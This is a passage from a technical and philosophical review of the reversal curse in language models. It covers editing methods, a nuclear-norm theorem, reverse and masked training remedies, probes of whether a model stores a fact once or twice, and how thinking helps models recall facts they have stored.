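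Guo and colleagues did much better with two masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text. Their editing method raised reverse accuracy from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA-8B and from 20.3% to 83.6% in Dream-7B by storing a second entry for each edit. An edit about France and Lyon, for example, would put one entry under "France" and another under "Lyon". They also found that the key in these models depends on how the relation is worded in the question, and that an edit fitted to a single sentence works poorly on paraphrases. Their method therefore averages over partly hidden versions of the sentence.

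Editing a model's weights can change the forward answer without changing the reverse one, so the two answers do not depend on exactly the same weights. This is weaker evidence about how ordinary training stores facts, because the edit is artificial and researchers chose its location for its effect on forward answers.

### A theorem about ties

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, prove that a simplified transformer trained only on forward facts cannot distinguish the right reverse answer from the wrong ones. The training data consist of facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob", with a different husband for each wife. When asked for Bob's wife, the model gives Alice exactly the same score as every other wife in the data.

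When each name is one token, this margin equals the difference between the two names' log-probabilities. So for a very small model, the theorem predicts what Berglund and colleagues found when they compared the right name with a random one.

The model in the proof has one layer and always gives equal attention to the person and the relation. The proof also represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband". This makes the result more interesting, because the model still ties despite having the information that the relations are converses.

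The tie arises because many settings of the weights fit the training data, and gradient descent, the usual training method, tends towards one with a small nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values). The forward facts do not require Bob to be linked more strongly to Alice than to other wives, so the solution with the smallest norm has no stronger link between them.

Ma and colleagues then add sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob", which they call an identity bridge. These contain no information about who is married to whom, but with them the theorem reverses, and the margin for the right answer becomes positive. A cut-down version with one couple, which ignores the relation words, shows how this can happen. Let the columns of a matrix stand for the inputs Alice and Bob, and the rows for the outputs Alice and Bob:

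$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & x \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The training data require the three 1s, which link Alice to Alice, Alice to Bob, and Bob to Bob, but leave open $x$, the link from Bob to Alice. For $x \le 1$ the nuclear norm of this matrix is $\sqrt{4 + (1-x)^2}$, which is smallest at $x = 1$. Without the identity sentences, the data require only the link from Alice to Bob, and the nuclear norm is smallest at $x = 0$. So the preference for small weights produces the reverse link only when the training data include the identity sentences.

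The trick was harder to carry out in a real model. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 randomly matched couples. With forward facts alone, the model got about 0% of the reverse questions right. Adding "The name of Alice is Alice" did not help, and the model often answered that the wife of Bob is Bob. Reverse accuracy rose to about 50% when the researchers instead added "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeated each forward fact six times. It was close to 100% when the names were one-token numbers and only 10% when they were three tokens long.

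The successful training text puts "Alice" after "the wife of Alice's husband" but never after "Bob", so the model had to transfer something from "Alice's husband" to "Bob", another way of referring to the same man. It often did, which is hard to explain if it had learned only how likely the training sentences were. But its success rate dropped steeply with longer names, which suggests that it had linked tokens more than people.

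### Training in more than one order

*The Factorization Curse* traces the problem to the order in which a model learns to predict a text. The text's probability can be written as a product of predictions made in many different orders. Left-to-right training fits only one of them, and nothing in it makes the network's predictions in the other orders agree with that one. On this account the failure extends beyond logical inference, so a model that has memorised a list of footballers, each name followed by a nationality and a position, should also have trouble naming a player of a given nationality.

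If the order of prediction is the cause, then training in other orders should help, and the most direct way to do that is to add reversed text. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once as written and once backwards. The model still predicts from left to right, but in a backwards sentence about Tom Cruise's birth, his mother's name comes before his. Reversing the order of all the words also turns her name into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", which is little use to a model that has to write "Mary Lee Pfeiffer". They got much better results when they kept names whole, or cut the text into random segments and reversed only the order of the segments. In a test with artificial five-word names, reversing the text word by word gave 2% accuracy, and keeping names whole gave 100%.

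Another way is to hide tokens and train the model to restore them from the text on both sides. "The Factorization Curse" found that this worked when the share of hidden tokens varied randomly between none and all, but not when it was fixed at, say, 15%. With a fixed share, the model rarely has to restore a whole name, because part of the name is usually still visible. Masked diffusion models learn in much the same way as the method that worked. "An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse" instead fine-tuned Llama, a left-to-right model, to restore hidden tokens while attending in both directions, then tested it from left to right as usual.

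| What the remedy adds | Model and task | Reverse accuracy without it | With it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backwards text, names whole | Llama-2 7B, invented celebrities | 0% | 89.7% | Golovneva and colleagues |
| Backwards text, random segments | Llama-2 7B, invented celebrities | 0% | 99.0% | Golovneva and colleagues |
| Two-way attention and hidden tokens | Llama-7B, invented celebrities | 0% | 68.3% | *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* |
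| Hidden tokens at random rates | Small models, name from birth date | 0% | 68% | *The Factorization Curse* |
| Masked diffusion | LLaDA-8B, parents and children | 0.5–15.9% (three left-to-right models) | 48.3% | Jeon and colleagues |
| Identity bridge | Llama-3.2 1B, invented couples | about 0% | about 50% | Ma and colleagues |

The results in the table are not directly comparable because the tests and scoring rules differ. The best evidence that the training objective matters comes from GLM, a model that can learn either by filling in blanks or by predicting the next token. "An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse" fine-tuned two sizes of GLM both ways on the same invented celebrities. Reverse accuracy was 88% and 74% after training to fill in blanks, and 0% for both sizes after training to predict the next token.

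The remedies are less complete than they look from these numbers. All the celebrity results in the table are for producing a name from a description. When the training text put the description first and the model had to produce the description from the name, two-way attention made the right description more likely but hardly increased the number of exact answers. Training on backwards text gave only 6% accuracy when names were kept whole, and 70% when random segments were. Results on real text were also modest. "The Factorization Curse" trained small models on Wikipedia passages, and hiding tokens at random rates raised reverse accuracy from 4.3% to 7.9% but lowered forward accuracy from 14% to 11%.

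Some remedies also make the model confuse the two directions. "The Factorization Curse" tested this with artificial chains of three items, A, B and C, in that order. When asked for the item before or after B, a model trained on simple reversed text gave the one on the wrong side 44% of the time. The errors disappeared when the researchers marked the reversed passages with extra tokens. Training with tokens hidden at random rates did not cause these errors.

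Golovneva and colleagues trained models on backwards copies of biographies with the names kept whole. Given all of a person's details, the model produced the full name 99% of the time. When asked only for the last name, it was right 0.3% of the time. A person who knows that someone is called Daphne Barrington can normally give her last name. The model could apparently produce the last name only after the first, as one would expect if it had stored the name as a fixed string of words.

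### What masking changes inside the model

Jeon and colleagues argue that hiding tokens during training does not by itself explain why masked diffusion models do better on reverse questions. Training on "A is B" with A hidden teaches the model to restore A when B is to its right. A reverse question puts B on the left, an order the model was not trained on.

Their answer is that the model stores the link in a way that does not depend on position. In a one-layer model, a visible token B at position $j$ adds

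$$\alpha_{i,j}\,Y_{A,B}$$

to the score of A at the hidden position $i$. The weight $Y_{A,B}$ is the same wherever B stands, and the attention $\alpha_{i,j}$ determines how much of it reaches the hidden position. Restoring A in the forward sentence strengthens $Y_{A,B}$, and the model can then use the same weight for the reverse question, provided that it still attends to B. Jeon and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the attention scores for the two arrangements tend to rise and fall together.

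They tested this by changing how one-layer models encode position. If position affects only attention, the weight can be shared, but if the model adds position to each token's representation, the link may depend on where the token is. With ten-token sequences, reverse accuracy was 43.1% and 99.8% for two encodings that affect only attention, 11.5% for encoding that adds position to the token's representation, and 0% for a one-layer left-to-right model. All of these models answered at least 98% of forward questions correctly. The larger diffusion models showed the same correlation in attention, though the proof does not extend to them.

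### Why facts in the prompt are easier to reverse

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared fine-tuning a model on a set of facts with putting the same facts in its prompt. They used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and the invented celebrities from Berglund and colleagues' experiment. In each case, they compared the probabilities the model gave to four names after a description. With the whole dataset in the prompt, the right name was nearly always the most probable. After fine-tuning it almost never was, although guessing would have been right a quarter of the time. The fine-tuned model gave higher probabilities to names that had followed descriptions in training, whatever the description was.

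Lampinen and colleagues attribute the gap between learning from the prompt and fine-tuning to different inductive biases, meaning that the two favour different kinds of generalisation. The way attention works may explain part of the gap. If the facts are in the prompt, both the name and the description come before the point where the model has to answer, so it can find the description and copy the name next to it. During fine-tuning on the same sentence, the model had to predict the name before the description appeared.

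They also suggest that the reversed facts are implicit in the training data and that further computation can make them accessible. To test this, they prompted a model to write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences of the training sentences, and added these to the fine-tuning data. Accuracy on reverse questions then rose to about the level reached with the dataset in the prompt. The model had the original sentences in its context when it reversed them, so this does not show that a model can recover the reversed fact from its weights.

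One result from Lampinen and colleagues limits premise 3, that the probability of a reversed sentence often does not rise. They built a dataset about 110 categories of animals and objects, replacing the real words with made-up ones. After ordinary fine-tuning on it, the model did better than chance on reversals. Related facts in the dataset may have helped. For example, learning "eagles have wings" as well as "birds include eagles" could help a model connect eagles with birds when "eagles" comes first. Most facts in real training text have related facts like this, but those about the invented celebrities had none. Fine-tuning still did worse than putting the dataset in the prompt, and they tested only one model.

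### A missing route or a missing fact

The gradient explanation supports the string-bound reading by showing why the failure was to be expected. Training changed the weights as needed to raise the probability of certain continuations. But the same objective can lead to narrow or broader generalisation, so the string-bound reading does not follow from the objective alone. The models in Berglund and colleagues' experiment answered forward questions in new wordings, though training had not rewarded those exact wordings. With the identity bridge, models trained on next-token prediction even produced about half of the reverse answers.

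The limited-retrieval reading is right that, in the one-layer model, the weight from A to B contains enough information to answer the reverse question. Someone who could inspect the weights could look for the input that raises the score of B the most, and would find A. A phone book sorted by name contains the owner of every number in the same sense. However, the model computes its answer to the reverse question from the weights from B, and training put nothing about A there. Training stored only the forward association, which this computation does not use, so there is no stored reverse answer for the model to retrieve.

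Whether that entry counts as a state representing the fact depends on what else the model can do with it. Keeling and Street treat a credence as a real state that helps explain behaviour, and the entry does explain the forward answers. If the model could also use the entry to confirm a name that someone else supplied, the case that it stores the fact would be stronger.

The cue-bound reading fits the mechanism best, since the lookup works from the subject across many wordings but doesn't work from the object. Remedies that remove the curse may leave this arrangement in place. In the one-layer diffusion model, hiding A strengthens $Y_{A,B}$ and hiding B strengthens $Y_{B,A}$, which are separate weights. Guo and colleagues' editor also needs an entry for each direction. Coda-Forno and colleagues' masking experiments support this view too, although Wang and Sun trace the curse to inconsistent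 representations of the same concept. Under Premise 1, a believer's probabilities for equivalent sentences all depend on one credence. A model with two separate entries could answer both questions correctly without having such a credence.

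## Whether a model that can reverse stores one fact or two

A model that correctly names both Tom Cruise's mother and Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son could do so in two ways. It may answer both questions using a direction-neutral representation, a single state that represents how the two people are related. Or it may have one entry that leads from Cruise to Pfeiffer and another that leads from Pfeiffer to Cruise. A French–English dictionary works in the second way. It gives "dog" under "chien" in one half and "chien" under "dog" in the other, and correcting a mistake in one half doesn't change the other.

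Researchers have investigated whether a model that can reverse stores one fact or two by examining its internal states, and by changing facts in one direction to see whether the other direction changes too.

### What masked training teaches

Coda-Forno and colleagues compared three training objectives, namely next-token prediction, masked language modelling and masked fine-tuning. In masked language modelling, the model restores hidden tokens. Masked fine-tuning adapts this idea to left-to-right models by putting a copy of the sentence with gaps before the complete sentence. For the fact "A > B", the model might read "_ > B" and then have to predict "A > B", so it has already seen B when it predicts A. The paper calls A the source and B the target.

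They used four benchmarks. The simplest was an artificial language of three-token facts, with 1,000 entities and 20 relations that each had an inverse. Another consisted of nonsense comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The other two were the invented celebrities from Berglund and colleagues' experiment and Lampinen and colleagues' made-up hierarchy of categories. The models saw many facts in both orders, so they could learn that the relations were reversible. They saw the test facts only in the forward order and then had to answer reverse questions about them.

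| Benchmark | Next-token prediction | Masked language modelling | Masked fine-tuning | Masking that never hides the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial language | near 0% | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | near 0% | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | near 0% | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Masking also helped on the hierarchy of categories. For the comparisons and celebrities, the gap between the two masking methods is hard to interpret because the researchers used a different model for each method. They used BERT-Large, with 340 million parameters, for masked language modelling and Gemma-3, with 4 billion, for masked fine-tuning.

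For the last column, training hid the relation and the target but never the source. The source appeared in every sentence, but the models never had to predict it, and they failed every reverse question. Similarly, when masked language modelling never hid the target, the model got 0% on forward questions, although the target was visible in every training example. Both results suggest that the model learns to produce a name only when training requires it to predict that name.

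The successful models had learned more than an association between two names. Given "glon are more dangerous than", they never answered "femp", which would have made the sentence false. They could also use what they had learned in a new word order. In the artificial language, a model that had practised restoring A in "_ > B" could produce A after "B <". Jeon and colleagues saw something similar in LLaDA, a large masked diffusion model. When they fine-tuned it only on sentences like "Alice's child is Bob", the probability of "Alice" as the answer to "Bob's parent is" rose steadily but stayed below the forward probability.

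Left-to-right models can also infer the converse of a relation if the names stay in the same order. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, trained small models from scratch on family relations. Some test families appeared in sentences like "A is the father of B" but never in sentences like "B is the son of A". The best models answered "Who is the son of A?" with B more than 95% of the time, so they had learned how "son" relates to "father". Accuracy fell substantially when the question put the names in the opposite order.

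An entry of this kind serves two relations, but it still starts from one particular name.

### Distances and difference vectors

To find out whether the models that could reverse had one representation or two, Coda-Forno and colleagues compared their hidden states. They took the activations in the feed-forward layers at the point where the model fills in the answer. After "A >" the model is about to produce B, and after "B <" it is about to produce A. They measured how far apart the two states were by cosine distance,

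$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

which is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. They then compared this with the distances between the forward state and the states for other facts, some of them related, and averaged over 20 facts. For masked language modelling they also had a baseline, the distance between the states for one fact with the answer hidden and with it visible.

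The model's state for the reverse fact was far from its state for the forward fact under both masking methods. After masked language modelling, it was about as far away as the state for an unrelated fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues accept that the two states need not be identical, but they would expect a unified representation to bring them closer than those of unrelated facts.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two states lead to different answers. A person with a single memory of the Cruise family would also be in different states when about to say "Pfeiffer" and when about to say "Cruise". In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) distinguishes dispositional attitudes, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, from occurrent ones, which are active at the time. He suggests that a neural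 network's weights would encode the dispositional attitudes and its activations the occurrent ones. The cosine distances compare activations, but whether the model stores one entry or two is mainly a question about its weights.

Two states can also be far apart and still be related by a rule. In some models of word meaning, for example, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" is close to "queen" minus "woman", so a single offset captures the relationship. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for a similar signature of reversal. For each fact they computed two differences,

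$$\Delta_{\text{rev}} = F_1 - R_1, \qquad \Delta_2 = F_1 - F_2$$

where $F_1$ is the state for the fact, $R_1$ the state for its reverse, and $F_2$ the state for another fact. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to tell which differences came from reversals. If reversing a fact always shifted the state by roughly the same vector, the classifier would do well. An accuracy of about 50% would mean that it was guessing.

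The classifier could not distinguish reversals from comparisons with unrelated facts after masked fine-tuning, and after masked language modelling it mainly confused reversals with comparisons between facts that shared a source. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably stored the reverse direction as an additional entry, though they note that their test detects only linear structure and does not rule out a systematic nonlinear mapping.

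The test can miss some linear mappings too, so a model could fail it despite having a single reusable operation for reversal. Suppose the state for a fact has two halves, $(a, b)$, one for each entity, and the model reverses every fact by swapping them, which is a linear operation. The difference between a fact and its reverse is then $(a-b,\ b-a)$, and the difference between two unrelated facts is $(a-c,\ b-d)$. If the same entities occur equally often in both roles, both kinds of difference average to zero. Logistic regression relies on a difference between the averages, so with enough data it would do no better than chance.

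### One entity in two roles

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, start from entities rather than facts. The binding problem is how a brain or network combines information spread across it into a unified percept or concept. Someone who reads about the city that held the 2024 Summer Olympics, and later about the centre of political change in the French Revolution, connects both with Paris. Wang and Sun conjecture that transformers often fail to make such connections. A model represents Mary Stone in its lower layers when it reads her name as the subject of a sentence, and in its upper layers when it is about to produce her name as the answer. If the two representations don't match, what the model learns about her in one role is not available in the other.

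Wang and Sun first tested this without names. Each entity and each relation got its own learnable vector, and ordinary left-to-right transformers had to predict the third item of facts like (Tom, wife, Mary). The training data contained both directions for one group of entities and one direction for another, and the test asked for the missing directions. The models scored between 0.81 and 0.975 on mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for ranking the right answer first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. When Wang and Sun gave each entity a two-token name and trained the models on the names, accuracy was 0.0% regardless of model depth.

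The success without names conflicts with the idea that a model must practise predicting the source. Left-to-right training on (Tom, wife, Mary) never requires the model to predict Tom. One likely explanation is that training still changes Mary's vector, which the model also uses when Mary is the subject. But the entities in Coda-Forno and colleagues' artificial language were also single tokens, and models trained on next-token prediction still scored near zero. The amount of training may partly explain the difference, since Wang and Sun trained their models for three million steps. They also used more entities and reported the best score that any saved version of the model reached on the test facts.

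To get the same benefit with names, they used a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which makes predictions about representations instead of words. It works in three steps:

1. A recognition module reads the name "Tom Smith" and turns it into a vector.
2. A semantic module takes this vector and the relation "wife", and predicts a vector for the answer.
3. Training pulls the prediction towards the vector that the recognition module produces for "Mary Stone", and away from its vectors for other entities in the same batch.

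The model therefore has to represent Mary the same way when she is the answer as when it reads her name. This was enough for it to answer many reverse questions without masking or reversed copies of the test facts. Deeper models performed worse, and performance fell further when more people shared a first or last name. With 20 people per name, some deeper models scored nearly zero.

Wang and Sun attribute this to entanglement, in which learning about one person disturbs what the model has stored about another. Suppose the last layer of the recognition module produces the vectors $a$ and $b$ for two people from the activations $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A training step of size $\eta$ on both people then changes $a$ by

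$$\Delta a = -\eta\,\lVert\alpha\rVert^2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} \;-\; \eta\,(\alpha^{\top}\beta)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}$$

where $L$ is the loss. The second term is the interference. With $\alpha = (1,1,0)$ and $\beta = (0,1,1)$, the factors are 2 and 1, so the correction meant for $b$ moves $a$ half as strongly as $a$'s own correction does. Similar names tend to produce overlapping activations. Wang and Sun reduced the overlap with a memory layer, a very wide layer in which each name activates only a few units, and performance improved a lot. Adding the memory layer to an ordinary transformer did not help, so they regard the mismatch between the two roles as the main obstacle.

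The architecture also let the model combine facts as it learned them. If it learns that X is 5, Y is 3, and X plus Y equals Z, it can add 5 and 3 to get 8, but it must reverse the third fact to conclude that Z is 8. On arithmetic problems with thousands of such facts, the model did better than o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two older models that had all the facts in their prompts.

Wang and Sun's design depends heavily on what they already knew about the task. They had to specify where in the network the concepts would be, and their memory layer assumes that every name belongs to a different entity. They note that this assumption would hinder learning where there are synonyms, so the layer would probably make the problem with coreferring names worse.

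### A relation that can be read both ways

*Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* provides the clearest case for a single stored fact. The researchers trained left-to-right transformers from scratch on 1,000 invented families. For half the families, they left out every statement about who someone's father or mother was, so the models had to infer these from facts about sons, daughters, husbands and wives. All the models learned the training facts perfectly. Those trained with weak weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero, did badly on the missing facts. With stronger weight decay, some runs reached nearly perfect accuracy on them, while others still failed.

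The researchers then tested whether a matrix could describe each relation in the model's internal representations. If $s$ and $o$ are the vectors for two people and $M$ is the matrix for "husband", the score

$$s^{\top} M\, o$$

should be 1 if $o$ is the husband of $s$, and 0 otherwise. Let Alice be $(1,0)$ and Bob be $(0,1)$, and let

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The score is 1 for Alice followed by Bob and 0 for Bob followed by Alice. Swapping the rows and columns of $M$ gives its transpose, $M^{\top}$, which scores 1 for Bob followed by Alice. The same numbers can therefore represent both "husband" and "wife".

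In a model that could infer the missing facts, such matrices picked out the right person more than 95% of the time in the middle layers, compared with 33% for guessing within the family. Their transposes worked well for the inverse relations. A constant offset, like the one between "king" and "queen", did about as well as guessing overall. In a model that could not infer the missing facts, no description worked well. The matrices are the researchers' own description of the model's states, and the researchers have not yet found the parts of the network that would do this computation.

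Editing gives more direct evidence. The researchers edited the models to change a woman's husband from B to B′, then checked whether the rest of the family's facts changed accordingly. The models had seen these families' facts in both directions, so they could have stored "husband" and "wife" separately. Both kinds of model learned the new husband. The change usually carried over in the models that could reverse, so that B′ now had the right wife and the children had B′ as their father, but it almost never did in the models that couldn't.

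This shows that a transformer trained on next-token prediction can link the two directions of a fact so that changing one changes the other. But the training data were small and tidy, with only eight relations, and the researchers don't know whether large language models contain similar structures. In tests with the BAKE benchmark, edits to larger left-to-right models usually changed only one direction.

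### Whether a proposition needs a single internal code

Whether two entries count against belief depends partly on what belief is. *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (Schwitzgebel, 2022) contrasts two theories. According to representationalism, someone who believes there is beer in the fridge has a stored representation with that content, available for reasoning. According to dispositionalism, to believe it is to be disposed to act and react as a believer would, for example by going to the fridge for a beer and being surprised to find none.

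Representationalists have the more obvious reason to care about the number of entries. In 1990, the philosophers Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that certain neural-network models of memory are incompatible with the ordinary conception of belief. One of their premises, as Stich later restated it, was that on this conception beliefs are "functionally discrete" states that can be interpreted and that help to cause other mental states. Someone who accepts this premise can ask which state is the model's belief about Cruise and his mother. If one entry produces the answer "Pfeiffer" and another produces "Cruise", neither entry does everything the belief is supposed to do. The two entries would already explain whatever the belief explains, and a prediction based on the belief would be wrong whenever only one of them changed.

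Chalmers gives an example of such a change, in which researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model even advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But it did not complete the prompt "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Chalmers takes this as a sign that the editing method had not found a robust representation of the proposition. This leaves open whether the model had one elsewhere.

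Yet representationalism, as Schwitzgebel defines it, allows a believer to store two representations of the same proposition in different forms. The more serious problem is that correcting one of a model's two representations may leave the other unchanged.

Dispositionalists can go further and say that the number of entries doesn't matter. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker's definition of belief, which *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes, mentions only how someone would act to satisfy their desires if the proposition were true. Chalmers holds that a system can have beliefs without a "language of thought", an internal code made of sentence-like symbols. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023), Schwitzgebel objects that representationalists have to say which of a huge number of nearly redundant representations a person has stored. "Cruise's mother is Pfeiffer" and "Pfeiffer's son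 is Cruise" are two such representations. If a friend's brain turned out to store this fact in both forms, or in only one, nobody would deny that she believes it. Coda-Forno and colleagues similarly grant that their masked models' behaviour arguably shows the right kind of generalisation, and that whether the models use separate memories is "an implementation debate".

This is a strong argument against requiring a single code, but the internal arrangement still matters. Someone who believes that Pfeiffer is Cruise's mother is also disposed to stop naming her as his mother if they learn that she has no son. A model with two independent entries lacks this disposition, even if it answers both questions correctly. Dispositionalists and representationalists therefore both have reason to ask whether the entries change together.

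The masked models meet this condition only in part. Training them on a forward sentence also taught them the reverse, so premise 3, that the probability of the reversed sentence often does not rise, is false for them. But this worked only if the training also hid the source, which suggests that the two answers agree because the same sentence trained both, and that changing one would not change the other. The models trained on invented families come closer to having the single credence that premise 1 assumes, because editing who a woman's husband was also changed the answer to the question about his wife.

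## Facts that models recognise but cannot recall

Calderon and colleagues tested whether models store facts that they fail to produce. They asked 13 models, from the small Gemma3-1B to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A language model wrote the questions, and the researchers checked by hand the facts on which the strongest models all failed a question.

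### Ten questions about each fact

One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. The Wikipedia passage mentions the band before Paterson, so a forward question names the band and asks for the bassist, and a reverse question names Paterson and asks for the band. Both come in two wordings, one close to Wikipedia's and one more conversational. Each of the four open questions also has a multiple-choice version. For the reverse question, the options are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue.

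The other two questions test encoding. One gives the model the passage up to just before Paterson's name, for it to continue. The other gives much the same passage and then asks the forward question.

Every model answered every question eight times. The grade $g(q)$ of a question is the number of correct answers divided by the number of correct and incorrect ones, leaving out answers too vague to judge. Calderon and colleagues then define

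$$f \text{ is encoded} \iff \exists q \in E_f:\ g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad f \text{ is known} \iff \forall q \in Q_f:\ g(q) > 0.5$$

where $E_f$ contains the two encoding questions about the fact $f$, and $Q_f$ the four open questions. A model encodes a fact if it usually gets at least one encoding question right, and knows it if it usually gets all four open questions right. Many models can "think", which means generating text for themselves before they answer. The researchers turned this off for the encoding questions, because a model that thinks might work out a fact instead of reproducing it.

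| Model | Encodes | Knows without thinking | Knows with or without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 76.7% |
| Gemma3-27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Gemma3-1B | 14.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95–98% of the facts, so few of their errors came from facts they had never stored. Larger Gemma models encoded many more facts than smaller ones, but the share of facts they encoded but did not know even with thinking also rose from 13% to 32%.

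Some of the gap between the facts that models encode and the facts they know could come from the definitions, so the gap may overstate how many facts the models store but cannot recall. A model has to pass only one of two questions to encode a fact, but all four to know it. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each question, independently of the others, it would encode 99% of the facts ($1 - 0.1^2$) and know 66% of them ($0.9^4$), even though no question was harder than any other. Real models are more likely to pass one question about a fact if they pass another, which would make this effect smaller.

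The encoding test also does little to separate the three readings. The model has to continue a passage that it probably saw in training, and it would do this well even if it had learned only how likely certain sentences are. Evidence that the model has a state representing the fact has to come from the other questions.

### Reverse questions with options

Comparing forward and reverse questions is fairer, because the same standard applies to both. GPT-5 answered the forward questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded and the reverse questions for 74%. All but one of the 13 models did worse on the reverse questions. But when the questions were multiple choice, nine models did better on the reverse questions and the other four did about equally well on both.

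Calderon and colleagues argue that a model without a two-way association should struggle with reverse questions in any format. Since the models could pick out the right answer, the researchers conclude that the models store the association and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

They checked whether looking only at encoded facts had biased the comparison, since the encoding questions have the same answers as the forward questions. The pattern was the same when they included all the facts, encoded or not, and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people with people.

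The extra information in some reverse questions may matter more. These questions needed it to have only one answer. Many films premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, for example, so the question about *There's Still Tomorrow* also mentions its director, Paola Cortellesi. A model that knew who directed the film could pick it from four options without knowing where it premiered. This may partly explain why reverse questions were often easier than forward ones in multiple choice.

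Changing the wording had no detectable effect. The researchers compared the two wordings for each model, with and without thinking, on forward, reverse and multiple-choice questions. None of the 104 tests was significant after correction for multiple testing. This fits the cue-bound reading, which holds that knowledge survives rewording but depends on direction. However, the tests compared overall success rates, so they could not show whether a model answered different facts correctly under each wording.

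Recall also depended on how popular the subject was. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts in the first group and 63.3% in the second. Popular subjects probably appear in many more contexts in the training data, which would give models more ways to retrieve the same fact.

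### What thinking adds

Thinking raised GPT-5's score by 12 percentage points on forward questions and 19 on reverse ones, which cut the gap between them from 9 points to 2. In models trained to think, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that they encoded but could not recall without thinking, compared with at most 20% of the facts that they did not encode. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that thinking mainly helps models access facts they have already stored.

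Thinking also increased the number of questions that models trained to think got right nearly every time. More varied answers could explain why one of the eight is more likely to be right, but not this greater consistency. Gemma3 models, which had no such training and were only prompted to reason step by step, became less consistent.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why thinking helps with questions that require no reasoning. They used three models whose thinking can be turned on and off, and two sets of 1,000 short factual questions. They drew up to 100 answers to each question and measured how often at least one of the first $k$ answers was right. If a model has probability $p$ of giving the right answer in one attempt, this is

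$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

An answer with $p = 0.05$ will almost certainly appear in 100 attempts, but one with $p = 0.001$ will appear only about 10% of the time. Thinking improved the results even when the number of attempts, $k$, was large, and the gain was often greatest there, so it must have produced answers that were very unlikely without it. Questions labelled as complex did not clearly benefit more than simple ones.

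Some of the benefit of thinking came from the extra computation, regardless of the text's content. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the thinking of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the sentence once helped less. Accuracy rose with longer filler up to a point and then fell, and it never got as high as with real thinking.

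The rest seems to come from recalling related facts. The researchers extracted the facts the model had mentioned while thinking, deleted any statement that gave away the answer, and put the remaining facts in the prompt with thinking turned off. The model did better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length. For example, it gave a wrong name when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, but correctly named Birendra after reading a list of the first nine.

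Recalling wrong facts seems to make a wrong final answer more likely. On the harder set, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the checkable facts in the thinking were right, and 26.4% when at least one was wrong. Some of this difference arises because hard questions produce more errors in both the recalled facts and the final answer, but a smaller difference remained between answers to the same question.

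*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four models trained to reason and found that by default they do not reason as well as they can when recalling facts. An explicit prompt to think step by step improved their recall, although models do not need one for mathematics. Reinforcement learning could also train them to retrieve stored knowledge better. Whether a model answers correctly therefore depends partly on how well it retrieves what it has stored.

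### Looking up each option

The best objection to this use of multiple choice is that the options supply the answer the model could not produce. A model that stores facts only in the forward direction can then answer a reverse question by looking up each option. Similarly, someone with a phone number, four possible owners and a phone book sorted by name can find the right owner by looking up each name.

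Suppose a model has learned only which description follows each name. It gets a description $B$ and four names $A_1, \dots, A_4$, which are equally likely to begin with and one of which must be right. By Bayes' theorem,

$$P(A_i \mid B) = \frac{P(B \mid A_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} P(B \mid A_j)}$$

All the probabilities on the right-hand side go from name to description. If the description has a probability of 0.5 given the correct name and 0.001 given each of the three wrong names, the correct name ends up with 0.5/0.503, or about 99%. Without the options, the sum would include every name the model has learned, and the model would have to search them all before starting its answer.

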